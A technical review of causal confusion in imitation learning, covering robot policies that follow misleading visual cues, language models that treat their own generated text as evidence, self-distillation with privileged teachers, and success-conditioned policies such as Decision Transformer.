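| Change to the training | Did the wrong task, before and after | Did the instructed task, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Xing: third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0.6 → 0 | 20% → 75% |
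| Xing: redrawn viewpoints | 0.6 → 0.15 | 20% → 55% |
| Kim: code for the next moments | 47% → 0% | 30% → 80% |
| Kim: code for the present moment | 47% → 0% | 30% → 83% |

The gain here seems to have come from the code staying the same when the viewpoint changed. It did not depend on predicting the future, since the last two rows are too close together to separate. The simulation results support this. A policy that predicted future codes from an ordinary video encoder, which kept viewpoint information, never completed the instructed task and scored 0.65 for doing the wrong one. With viewpoint-independent codes, the full method succeeded 58% of the time and scored 0.05 for doing the wrong task.

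### Distractors and empty grasps

A robot's successful movements can also create a misleading cue. As an expert reaches for an object, the object fills the view of the camera on the robot's wrist. A clone can therefore learn to grasp whatever looks large in that camera. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real robot with π0.5, a successor to π0, after fine-tuning it on 500 pick-and-place demonstrations. A distracting object was placed close to the wrist camera but away from the path to the target. The robot went for the distractor in 68% of 50 trials.

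The policy had at least partly learned to use the instructions, since the robot selected the right object in 88% of trials when the experimenters changed which object the instruction named. Without a wrist camera, it chose the distractor in only 12% of trials, but it found the instructed object in just 48%. A low distractor rate therefore doesn't show that a policy chooses well, because the rate can also fall when the policy loses information it needs.

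Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the gripper closes on nothing. In successful demonstrations, the expert always lifts after closing the gripper. The fine-tuned robot lifted in 94% of trials where it had secured the object and 82% of trials where its gripper was empty, so whether the grasp had succeeded affected its behavior very little. This resembles the copycat problem, except that the cue is a familiar sequence of movements rather than a repeated action.

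But the evidence for a wrong cue is weaker here than in the viewpoint tests. None of the successful demonstrations showed what to do after an empty grasp. The policy may have relied on the sequence because its training data had no example in which the sequence and the outcome called for different actions. In the tests with swapped viewpoints, the training data did include demonstrations of the task the policy failed to perform.

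The remedy, also called PerturBot, changes the training data in three ways. It inserts distractors into the wrist images without changing the correct action, makes the instructions more detailed, and adds segments of random or failed movement labeled with what the robot actually did. For example, part of a failed attempt to pick up a bowl might be labeled as moving the empty gripper left and opening it. With all three changes, the robot chose the distractor in 20% of trials and lifted after an empty grasp in 24%. Its success in ordinary pick-and-place rose from 42% to 84% over 50 test layouts.

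Each addition mainly corrected the matching fault. With only distractors added, the policy chose a distractor 36% of the time, down from 68%, but it still lifted after 80% of empty grasps, down from 82%. With only random and failed movements added, it lifted after 44% of empty grasps, compared with 80% when the same duration of extra successful demonstrations was added instead.

Liu and colleagues also propose an offline test that can detect wrong cues before anyone runs the robot. It edits a recorded input in two ways. Some edits should leave the action alone, such as adding a distractor, while others should change it by a known amount, such as moving the target. If R is how much the policy's action changes when it should not, and S is the fraction of the required change it makes when it should, both limited to the range from 0 to 1, the score is

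score = 2 · S · (1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 and S = 0, and scores zero. The fine-tuned π0.5 scored between 0.19 and 0.28 on visual, language and movement edits, and PerturBot scored between 0.53 and 0.62. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with good performance in trials designed to expose wrong cues, and 0.31 with ordinary task success. The test changes the cue and the correct action separately, which a comparison with held-out demonstrations does not do.

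### Failures that may only be poor generalisation

Many studies that mention shortcuts or causal confusion report only that a policy fails when its surroundings change. Kim and colleagues report results on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test with altered scenes. The OpenVLA-OFT policy's success rate fell from 95% to 10% when the camera moved, but was 94% with new backgrounds. Another policy, UniVLA, fell from 96% to 21% when the images became noisy. Noise doesn't indicate a different task, and it can obscure both the target and any misleading detail. Neither drop shows that a policy followed a wrong cue, because the policy may have failed to recognize what it was looking at.

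The same doubt applies to an experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*. They trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one hand to the other while six other cubes lay on the table. Performance dropped drastically when they removed those six cubes. The cubes had no bearing on the task, so the policy must have been sensitive to something irrelevant in the picture. It may have been using the cubes to guide its movements, or their absence may have made the whole image unfamiliar. Moving the six cubes and checking whether the arms followed would help distinguish these explanations. Chen and colleagues improved the results with a version of de Haan and colleagues' causal-graph search, again only in simulation.

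Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, provide a mixture of both kinds of evidence. They first train the part of the policy that produces movements without any images, by giving it the position the robot's hand should reach. Images come in later, through a narrow channel that training pushes to preserve that position. On a real robot with three household tasks, they compared this method with ordinary training of the same model:

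| Condition | Ordinary training | Narrow visual channel |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 74.7% | 88.0% |
| New lighting | 53.3% | 70.0% |
| Top camera only | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| Added distractors | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Each of the last three rows is based on 30 trials per policy, so each gain is four or five trials. The gains show better generalisation, but the ordinary policy could have failed for many reasons. The method also helped when conditions matched those in training, so part of the gain may be unrelated to shortcuts.

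Another test by Lin and colleagues bears more directly on wrong cues. They changed the goal in the instruction while keeping the scene and the robot's position fixed. The ordinary policy continued toward the original goal, while the other policy turned toward the new one. The ordinary policy's failure is the same kind as in the viewpoint tests, but Lin and colleagues show it only in example trajectories and give no success rate.

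### Whether more data and more variety help

Larger datasets have not removed the problem so far. The policies that picked up the Coke can had trained on a collection of over a million episodes. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by fine-tuning π0.5 on between 125 and 1,000 demonstrations, keeping the number of training steps fixed. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary fine-tuning and the second is for PerturBot.

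| Demonstrations | Task success | Chose the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% / 48% | 74% / 38% | 86% / 46% |
| 250 | 36% / 66% | 70% / 28% | 84% / 34% |
| 500 | 42% / 84% | 68% / 20% | 82% / 24% |
| 1,000 | 48% / 96% | 66% / 14% | 80% / 18% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, eight times as many demonstrations raised task success by 18 points but reduced the two faults by only 8 and 6 points. These fault rates come from 50 trials each and are uncertain by more than 10 points either way, so the small reductions could be due to chance. Anyone who looked only at task success would conclude that the policy was improving steadily. With PerturBot, more data reduced both faults substantially because the larger datasets also contained more cases where the cue and the correct action disagreed.

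The test covers one kind of task and a modest range of data. It also uses the same model throughout, so it does not show whether a larger network would follow the wrong cues less often.

More varied training data helps only if it breaks the link between the cue and the task. In simulations by Xing and colleagues, policies relied less on the viewpoint when each part of the data covered a wider range of viewpoints, or when the ranges in the two parts were closer together. Including more object positions in each part, with matching instructions, also helped the two models that took instructions as input. But when the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own, so that the viewpoint identified the task, the success rate of one model, MiniVLA, fell to zero in the swapped test.

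Varied pretraining also does not reliably stop a policy from learning the wrong cues during fine-tuning. Xing and colleagues note that the developers of π0.5 largely avoided the Open X-Embodiment dataset and used data in which they systematically varied chosen factors. But after Liu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a few hundred similar demonstrations, it went for the distractor in two out of three trials.

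## Do language models treat their own text as evidence?

For a language model, the experts are the people who wrote its training text, and θ is whatever they knew, wanted or felt but didn't write down. A reviewer who names a paper's author has usually seen the title page. A model trained on such reviews gets the name without the title page, so it learns that a name stated in a review is probably right.

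*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* describes how such a model might answer a question about a paper when it has no good information about who wrote it. The model picks the name Maxwell at random, and its input then contains the statement that Maxwell is the author. In human writing that statement would be good evidence, so the model continues as though it were true and repeats the name or builds on it. Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. Self-delusion could explain why a hallucination persists and grows, but it does not explain the first guess.

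### Which words count as evidence

Ortega and colleagues derive the error for a text of four words. A user types the first word, the model produces the second, the user types the third, and the model has to predict the fourth. If the model treats all three earlier words as the work of people who know θ, its belief about θ is

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

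But the model produced the second word without knowing θ, so the correct belief is

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The factor for the second word has dropped out, as the factor for the chosen box did in the prize-or-frog game. The second word still appears in the last factor because the user may be responding to it. A trained network doesn't calculate either formula, but the best prediction of human text includes the factor for the second word.

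Some invented figures show how much that factor can matter. Suppose ten names are equally plausible for the author, and people who name an author are right 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. If a person writes "Maxwell", the probability that Maxwell is the author becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1/9) = 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9

If the model wrote the name as a guess, the correct probability is still 0.1. Suppose the user then objects, and that users object to half of all wrong names and a tenth of all right ones, so an objection is five times as likely if the name is wrong. If the model counted its own word as evidence, the objection would lower its odds for Maxwell from 9:1 to 1.8:1, which is still a probability of 64%. If it left its own word out, the odds would fall from 1:9 to 1:45, a probability of about 2%.

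Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented conversation in which an ordering system says cheeseburgers are on the menu, a customer corrects it to tacos, and the system agrees. When the customer asks again, the system goes back to cheeseburgers. They attribute this to the system treating its own statement about cheeseburgers as evidence about the menu, although only the customer had supplied any. Self-delusion doesn't fully explain the dialogue, though, because the system had also written that tacos were on the menu.

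The error should be small if the user's text already reveals θ, for instance by including the title page. Otherwise, the model has to treat the same word differently depending on who wrote it. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word and its self-written version as separate symbols. Three words with two possible values each then have 4³ = 64 histories instead of 2³ = 8, and a chat model needs training on both versions of every word, because either speaker might use it. Chat systems mark where each speaker's turn begins, so the network can tell the versions apart, but it still has to learn to use that information. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the brain, where the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command so that it can tell the body's own movements from outside events, which researchers suspect is why people can't tickle themselves.

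A model still has reason to use what it has written. If it has worked out that 17 × 24 = 408, it can use the result without doing the multiplication again. The derivation leaves this benefit out because it assumes the model can draw every conclusion from its history at once. A real network does a limited amount of computation for each word, so its written working can help. It should rely on that working as far as its own calculations tend to be right, which may be much less than it would rely on a person who had looked up the answer.

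### Errors that are confident from the start

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "delusion" in a different sense, to mean a wrong answer in which the model has more confidence than it has, on average, in its correct ones. One of the paper's measures of confidence is how often the model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly, starting afresh each time. By that measure, between 17% and 53% of five models' wrong answers to general-knowledge questions were delusions.

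Errors this stable are unlikely to have started as random guesses, and Xu and colleagues link them to false statements in the training data and to how training proceeds. When they asked models to reconsider such answers, the models tended to confirm them. A model that learned a falsehood in training would also confirm it, without treating its own reply as evidence, so this behavior may not be self-delusion even though it resembles it.

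The Maxwell guess would usually fail their test. A model that picks at random among ten names will probably pick a different one next time, and this variation shows that it has low confidence until it has written a name. An experiment on self-delusion therefore has to compare the model's confidence before and after it writes the answer.

### What one inserted sentence can do

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model's written reasoning affects its next action. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole map, wrote its reasoning and chose to go left, right, up or down. Its input didn't include earlier moves, so the only text of its own that could influence its choice was its reasoning for that step.

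The researchers interrupted the reasoning at 240 points and recorded the probability of each move. They then added a sentence, worded as the model's own second thoughts, stating that the second most likely move was the correct one. The table shows how often the model switched to that move in the 201 cases where it had originally gone on to make a different one.

| Probability of the model's eventual move before the insertion | Switched to the inserted move |
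|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A similar sentence that named no move changed the model's preference in 9.6% of cases. A sentence that endorsed the leading move raised that move's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989. The content of the inserted sentence therefore mattered far more than the interruption itself.

In the last row of the table, the leading move was at least 19 times as likely as its closest rival, yet inserting one sentence still reversed their order in most cases. That row appears to rest on 40 insertions, so the true rate could be between about 47% and 76%. The effect of confidence is also less clear than it looks in the table, because models were usually more confident later in their reasoning. The correlation between confidence and switching was −0.42, but it shrank to −0.18 when Okcu and colleagues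 controlled for how far along the reasoning was.

They also showed the model the map from one decision followed by the beginning of its reasoning from another, using pairs in which it had chosen different moves. On average, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that had originally followed the reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally chosen for the map. Explicitly telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in just 5.8% of cases.

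The map was fully visible, so the model had no hidden facts about the grid to infer. But a person who states the correct move has usually worked it out first, and the model might not yet have done so. It could therefore treat the sentence stating the move as evidence that someone had worked it out, much as it might treat a name as evidence that someone had seen the title page.

It is less clear that the sentence works by changing what the model believes. The belief-action gap in the study's title measures how well a move fits the model's estimated beliefs and preferences. Okcu and colleagues trained classifiers to read the model's position from its internal activity, along with whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. Let Q(a) be the value of move a, averaged over the states that the classifiers consider possible.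 Then

gap = highest available Q − Q(move taken)

In the worked example, going up has a value of 3.95, but the model goes right, which has a value of 2.47, a gap of 1.48. Over 3,194 real decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But in states that the classifiers hadn't seen in training, they identified the model's exact position 35% of the time before it reasoned and 13% afterwards.

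These figures are rough, partly because the estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards. In a simpler check that supports the same conclusion, Okcu and colleagues asked the model factual questions about the map at many points during its ordinary reasoning. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but any of its answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but went that way anyway. Reasoning can evidently change a model's choice of move without changing its account of the map. In the prize-or-frog game, by contrast, a false belief about the box causes the false prediction.

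### Whether it matters who wrote the sentence

The inserted sentence was always worded as the model's own, so the experiment can't show whether authorship mattered. The model may be copying, since a move named at the end of the input is easy to repeat, whatever the sentence is evidence of.

Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *LMAct*, found a lot of repetition in tasks where self-delusion is an unlikely cause. They tested eight language models from 2024 on six tasks, with up to 512 expert demonstrations in the input. In the video game Phoenix, the models tended to repeat actions, such as holding down the fire button, which fires only one shot. None of the models they could test on the game did better than random play. The demonstrations didn't depend on anything hidden from the models, so the models had no missing information to infer from their own actions. Leaving the models' earlier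 actions in the input also mostly improved their scores.

Ruoss and colleagues mainly used fully observable tasks, partly to keep self-delusion from complicating their benchmark. They thought models should easily match experts on simple, fully observable tasks before being tested on partially observable ones.

Another possible explanation is that post-training rewards consistency, so a model might repeat "Maxwell" to match its earlier answer, even if it would still predict that a library catalogue lists somebody else. Or the model may treat any statement in its input as likely to be true, whoever made it.

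An experimenter could separate these explanations by attributing the same sentence to different authors. The statement that Maxwell wrote the paper could appear as the model's own guess, as the words of a librarian with the paper in hand, or as the words of a user who admits to guessing. The experimenter would then ask how likely the catalogue is to list Maxwell. If the model has no other information, the explanations predict these changes in its estimate:

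| | Model's own guess | Librarian | Guessing user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | None | Rises | None |
| Self-delusion | Rises | Rises | None |
| Trust in any text | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Copying | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Consistency in the model's answers only | None | Rises | None |

A sentence stating that Maxwell did *not* write the paper would distinguish copying from trust, because only copying would make his name more likely. The catalogue question matters because a model could repeat its earlier answer to stay consistent without changing what it expects about the outside world. The experimenter would also have to choose questions on which the model really guesses, and can identify them by sampling repeatedly from the beginning. The sentences that Okcu and colleagues inserted correspond most closely to the first column, although the experimenters wrote them.

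### What post-training could correct

The argument so far is about a model trained only to predict human text. Most models in use have had further training, much of it on their own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second network learns from the rankings to score answers, and the model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answers instead.

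*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* argues that such training should reduce self-delusion, as retraining on real outcomes did in the padlock experiment. If the model guesses authors' names and its trainers correct nine out of ten guesses, it can learn that its own statement is weak evidence. The proof covers decision problems with a clear reward, and the experiments use simple games, so the extension to chat models is still a conjecture.

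It also depends on the trainers having the right information. A rater who doesn't know who wrote the paper may prefer a confident "Maxwell" to an admission of ignorance. Even a well-informed rater may teach the model only to avoid naming an author when it is unsure. That would prevent many false statements, but the model might still treat its own text as evidence when it does guess. If the "Maxwell" answer goes uncorrected into the next model's training data, it looks like another person's testimony.

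### A teacher that has seen the answer

In on-policy self-distillation, a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the method's use in mathematics. A model called the student writes an answer to a problem. A copy called the teacher receives the problem, the correct solution and the student's answer. At each point in that answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next word. Training then reduces the relative entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

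D = Σ_v p_teacher(v) · log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

The sum runs over every word or word fragment v that the model can produce. The student trains on the average of D over its answer and is never given the solution.

This is very close to counterfactual teaching, with the solution as θ, so in principle the student should learn to stop treating its own guesses as evidence. But a teacher that has the solution has little reason to write "wait" or "let me check", just as the expert in the four-door task never tries codes on the first door.

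Suppose the student can't tell whether the answer is A or B. The teacher, in this invented example, gives a probability of 94% to the right answer, 1% to the wrong one, and 5% to a phrase that begins a check. Averaged over the two possibilities, each answer gets 47.5% and checking gets 5%. A student that matches these averages will state an answer 95% of the time, and half of those answers will be wrong.

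Some versions of the method measure relative entropy in the other direction, with the student's distribution first. The best student then follows a geometric average of the teacher's probabilities, which favours words that are reasonably likely under the teacher whichever answer is correct. In this example, that student would begin a check about 20% of the time.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues looked for this kind of pressure in real models in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026). They wrote six versions of the solution to each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full record of the reasoning. When the student (Qwen3-1.7B, a small model) wrote a word such as "wait", "but" or "check", the teacher on average gave that word a lower probability than the student had, whichever version of the solution was used.

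The pressure does not seem to explain when the training does harm. Zhang and colleagues found this pressure both in set-ups where accuracy rose and where it fell. When they relaxed the pressure on those words during training, the student's use of them hardly changed.

The solutions also contributed less than one might expect. In the main set-up, the teacher had its reasoning mode switched on and the student wrote short, direct answers during training. Zhang and colleagues then tested the student with its reasoning mode on:

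| What the teacher saw | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No solution | 1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.7 |
| The correct answer | 2.4 |
| A polished solution | 3.1 |
| A full record of the reasoning | 2.4 |

Most of the gain appeared without any solution, so it probably came from the student picking up habits of the teacher's reasoning mode. A polished solution added another 1.3 points, but this increase was not statistically reliable after Zhang and colleagues corrected for testing six versions. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full record added 2 points early in training. When the students wrote long reasoning instead of short answers during training, both models lost points with the same solutions.

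Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, counted expressions of doubt in trained students' answers. In the table below, the teacher saw the full solution, and the student had its reasoning mode off in both training and testing. The first two rows are for Qwen3-4B, and the last two are averages over three sizes of Qwen3.

| | Before training | Teacher without reasoning mode | Teacher with reasoning mode |
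|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing "wait" | 31.6% | 18.2% | 47.0% |
| Answers with a self-correction | 35.7% | 21.0% | 49.9% |
| Average accuracy | 15.8% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| Problems solved at least once in eight tries | 32.2% | 28.6% | 39.7% |

When the teacher and student both had reasoning mode off, expressions of doubt fell by about 40% and accuracy did not improve. This is what we would expect if a teacher given the solution passed on its certainty. But a teacher given the same solution with reasoning mode on had the opposite effect, so the teacher's style can matter more than its access to the solution.

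When both used the reasoning mode, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.7% and answers became 18% longer. Li and colleagues conclude that the method helps only under narrow conditions, and otherwise makes answers needlessly long, gradually lowers accuracy or causes the model to break down. They also cite Kim and co-workers, who say that detailed information in the teacher's input may suppress a language model's expressions of uncertainty and so harm its performance on new problems.

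A student that expresses less doubt may be overconfident, or it may have become better at mathematics and need to correct itself less. A direct test would compare the student's confidence in its answers with how often they are right. The accuracy figures also call for caution. Robert and Qader point out that AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these studies use as a test, has only thirty questions. One more correct answer adds over three points, and two runs that differ only in their random choices can be as much as fifteen points apart. Even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models, which may partly explain why the wrong answer seemed to help.

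Results for models that carry out tasks are more encouraging. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained models to serve shop customers and plan trips. The teacher saw a stronger model's actions in the same task, or hints based on them, but not the stronger model's reasoning. They report that their main method, which trains teacher and student together, did better than the usual sequence of training on a stronger model's full reasoning and then using reinforcement learning. On-policy self-distillation beat that sequence only in some cases.

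Their version of self-distillation also differs from the one in the mathematics studies, because it includes a reward for completing the task:

objective = expected reward − β · relative entropy of student to teacher

The number β sets how closely the student must follow the teacher. With this objective, a student that acts confidently on a wrong guess loses reward if the task fails, even if an informed teacher would have acted just as confidently. The usual sequence also ends with reinforcement learning, so the reward alone can't explain why the new methods did better. The reward may help explain why learning from an informed teacher did less harm here than in mathematics.

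## Does conditioning a model on success make it seek success?

Engineers can add reward to a clone's training without giving the clone anything to maximize. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) labels each moment of a recorded run with its return, the sum of the rewards from that moment to the end. The model learns to predict each action from the labels, situations and actions before it. When the model is used, an engineer sets the first label to a high return and lets the model act. After each action, the engineer lowers the label by any reward received, and the model acts again.

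The result is still a clone, but the engineer can now ask it for the actions that went with a good result. Chen and colleagues say that it outputs "the optimal actions". In their example, a model trained only on random walks through a network of points produces shortest paths when asked for the highest return. On a standard set of robot simulations, where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 46.4 for ordinary cloning and 63.9 for CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action.

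Selecting good recordings gives similar results. When Chen and colleagues cloned only the recordings with the highest returns, the best version of this method did about as well as the Decision Transformer in most environments. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out what the model learns from unlimited data. In situation s, with a requested return g, it takes action a with probability

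π(a | s, g) = P(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The first factor, P(a | s), is how often the recorded players took the action. The second, P(g | s, a), is how often the return g followed it. Someone who wanted to bring about g would choose the action with the highest P(g | s, a). The model multiplies the two factors, so a poor action that many players took can outweigh a good one that few took.

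In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 10% of players choose an action that succeeds 90% of the time, and the rest choose one that succeeds 10% of the time. Successes with each action make up 9% of all runs, so a model conditioned on success chooses each action half the time. It therefore succeeds 50% of the time, which is better than the players' 18% but worse than the 90% it would achieve by always choosing the first action.

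### The result comes last in the recording and first in use

In the recordings, the return label reflects everything that happened in the run, including things nobody could have known at the start. When the model acts, an engineer chooses the label before the run starts. Ortega and colleagues point out that setting a goal is therefore an action, and that conditioning on that goal gives the model false information about θ.

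Suppose players can take a sure payment of 1 or bet on a coin that pays 10 for heads and −10 for tails. Half of the recorded players bet. Here θ is how the coin will land. In every run that returned 10, the player bet and the coin landed heads, so conditioning on a return of 10 gives

P(bet | return = 10) = 1 and P(heads | return = 10) = 1

Asking for 10 does not affect the coin, which still lands heads half the time. A model asked for 10 always bets and earns 0 on average. The recorded players averaged 0.5, and anyone who took the sure payment got 1.

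Treating the request as an intervention would remove the false information about the coin, but it would also make the request useless. The action comes before the return, so setting the return from outside doesn't affect the action. P(bet | do(return = 10)) equals P(bet), or 1/2, and the model becomes an ordinary clone again. Choosing an action for its result requires intervening on the action. The average return is 0 after do(bet) and 1 after do(sure payment), so the sure payment is better.

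### The problem of luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies this failure in models that predict actions from a desired result. It can occur even when the requested result is modest. In the paper's gambling task, the recorded players choose equally often among three actions. One always pays 1, and another is a bet that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its losses. Of the runs that returned 1, two thirds came from the sure payment and one third from winning the bet. A model asked for 1 copies these proportions and earns (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average.

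They also prove when a model of this kind can reliably reach a goal. The condition is that knowing a run reached the goal doesn't help predict how the environment responded along the way. The coin bet fails this condition, because the chance of heads after a bet is 1/2 across all the recordings but 1 among those that returned 10.

Their remedy, ESPER, trains a network to sort the recordings into groups, so that a run's group reveals something about the player's actions but does not help a second network predict the environment's responses. ESPER then replaces each run's return with the average for its group. In the coin example, all bets would get the label 0 and all sure payments the label 1. An engineer who asked for 1, the highest label, would get the sure payment.

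The table shows the best average scores in two tasks, out of a maximum of 1. In the version of the puzzle game 2048 used here, the player wins by merging tiles until one shows 128.

| | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues also tested the methods on Connect Four against a partly random opponent. They report a best score of 0.8 for the Decision Transformer in one part of the paper and at most 0.2 in another, both below ESPER's 0.99. In 2048, using all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve the Decision Transformer. ESPER improved with more data, but it needs a good model of the environment's responses and can be sensitive to its training settings.

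Luck matters less if the environment nearly always responds to an action in the same way. Paster and colleagues argue that most standard tests are like this, which hides the problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound for such cases. Let ε be the largest chance, at any step, that the environment departs from its usual response, α the share of recorded runs that reached the requested return, and H the number of steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. The model's average return then falls short of the request by at most

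ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

If there is no randomness, the model achieves what the engineer asks for, provided some of the recordings did too. Over ten steps, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the model falls short by at most 1.2. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 12, which guarantees nothing because the model cannot earn more than 10.

Rare successes are a separate problem, even without randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task of H steps where any request that leads to the better first action needs about 10^(H/2) recordings, which is ten billion for 20 steps. The model also cannot, in general, combine the good first half of one run with the good second half of another, as methods that estimate the value of each step can.

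### What one round can improve

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives a more favourable result for a single, fixed definition of success. A policy that exactly copies the actions from successful runs succeeds at least as often as the recorded players. In a single decision, the relative gain is the variance in success rate across actions, with each action weighted by how often players took it, divided by the square of the players' average success rate.

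The gain is therefore tiny when the actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, players choose equally between an action that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the probability of choosing the better action from 50% to 50.5%, and the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better action would give a success rate of 50.5%.

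The coin bet does not contradict this guarantee. If success means getting 10, conditioning raises the success rate from 25% to 50%, even though average earnings fall. To make success track earnings, Russo rescales returns to the range from 0 to 1 and marks each run as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. A return of 10 then always counts as a success, −10 never does, and 1 does 55% of the time. The sure payment therefore succeeds more often than the bet, 55% against 50%. Conditioning now improves the policy, but only slightly, raising the probability of choosing the sure payment from 0.5 to 0.524.

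A stricter definition of success can produce larger gains, up to a point. Russo simulated a choice among 100 actions, one with an average reward of 0.9 and the others with averages of 0.5 and widely varying rewards. Counting only fairly high rewards as successes favoured the best action more strongly. When the threshold was too high, conditioning on success favoured the most volatile actions instead, and the average reward fell below that of choosing at random.

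*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that label each recording with the outcome it reached and then imitate the recording. It finds that existing methods of this kind do not necessarily improve the policy, though a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

Russo's guarantee also assumes that the players chose their actions using only information the model has. The expert in the prize-or-frog game always succeeds, so conditioning on success removes no recordings and leaves the ordinary clone, which succeeds half the time.

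### A good first move that most players waste

Conditioning on success can also favour the wrong action because the model's predictions reflect how the recorded players continued after that action, while the model itself will continue differently. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* calls this predictor-policy incoherence. It differs from self-delusion, in which the model draws a false conclusion about something hidden in its past.

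In the paper's example game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that begins with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose the recorded players choose at random. After a diamond, a player wins only by choosing two more, which happens a quarter of the time. After a heart, the player wins half the time. Bayes' rule gives

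P(diamond first | reward) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

A model conditioned on reward therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does, it always wins, because every recorded player who won after starting with a diamond played two more diamonds. Its first choice reflects the random players' one-in-four chance of winning after a diamond, even though its own chance is 1.

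This mistake lowers the win rate only because the heart is a gamble. If every sequence of cards had a fixed result, an exactly conditioned model would reproduce only winning sequences. Russo notes that text generation is deterministic in this way, because each new word is added to the text. If the text alone determines whether an answer is correct, a model conditioned exactly on correct answers would produce only correct answers. But exact conditioning requires predicting which beginnings lead to correct answers, and a trained network can only do this approximately.

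### Repeating the selection

The model in the card game can improve by learning from its own games. The trainer lets it play, keeps the games that earned the reward, trains it on those, and repeats. After the first round, a diamond start always wins and a heart start wins half the time, so the winning games contain twice as high a ratio of diamond starts to heart starts as the games the model played. The odds of starting with a diamond double each time, from 1/2 to 1, 2 and 4. These figures assume enough games to make the proportions exact:

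| Rounds of conditioning | Odds of a diamond start | Probability of a diamond start | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 4 | 80% | 90% |

The first round made the model less likely to start with a diamond, the best opening, but still raised its win rate because it stopped losing after diamond starts. By the ninth round, it would start with a diamond 99% of the time.

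*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* proves that repeated conditioning leads to an optimal policy under certain conditions. The problem must have a fixed starting situation and a finite number of situations, actions and steps. The policy must observe the whole situation. The reward must be 0 or 1, come at the end, and depend only on the last situation and action. The initial policy must also give every action a nonzero probability in every situation (full support).

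For a single decision, the proof is short. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of reward and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After k rounds, the policy is

π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) · P(reward | a)^k

The probability of any action with a lower chance of reward than the best one therefore shrinks toward zero, while equally good actions keep their original proportions. In a longer problem, the last decision settles first. The chance of reward after each earlier decision then approaches what it would be if all later decisions were made well, and the earlier decisions settle in turn.

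*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves a more general version that allows rewards of different sizes at any step. If the initial policy gives some actions probability 0, the policy converges to the best one that uses only the other actions. The excluded actions stay at probability 0 because multiplying 0 by any success rate gives 0.

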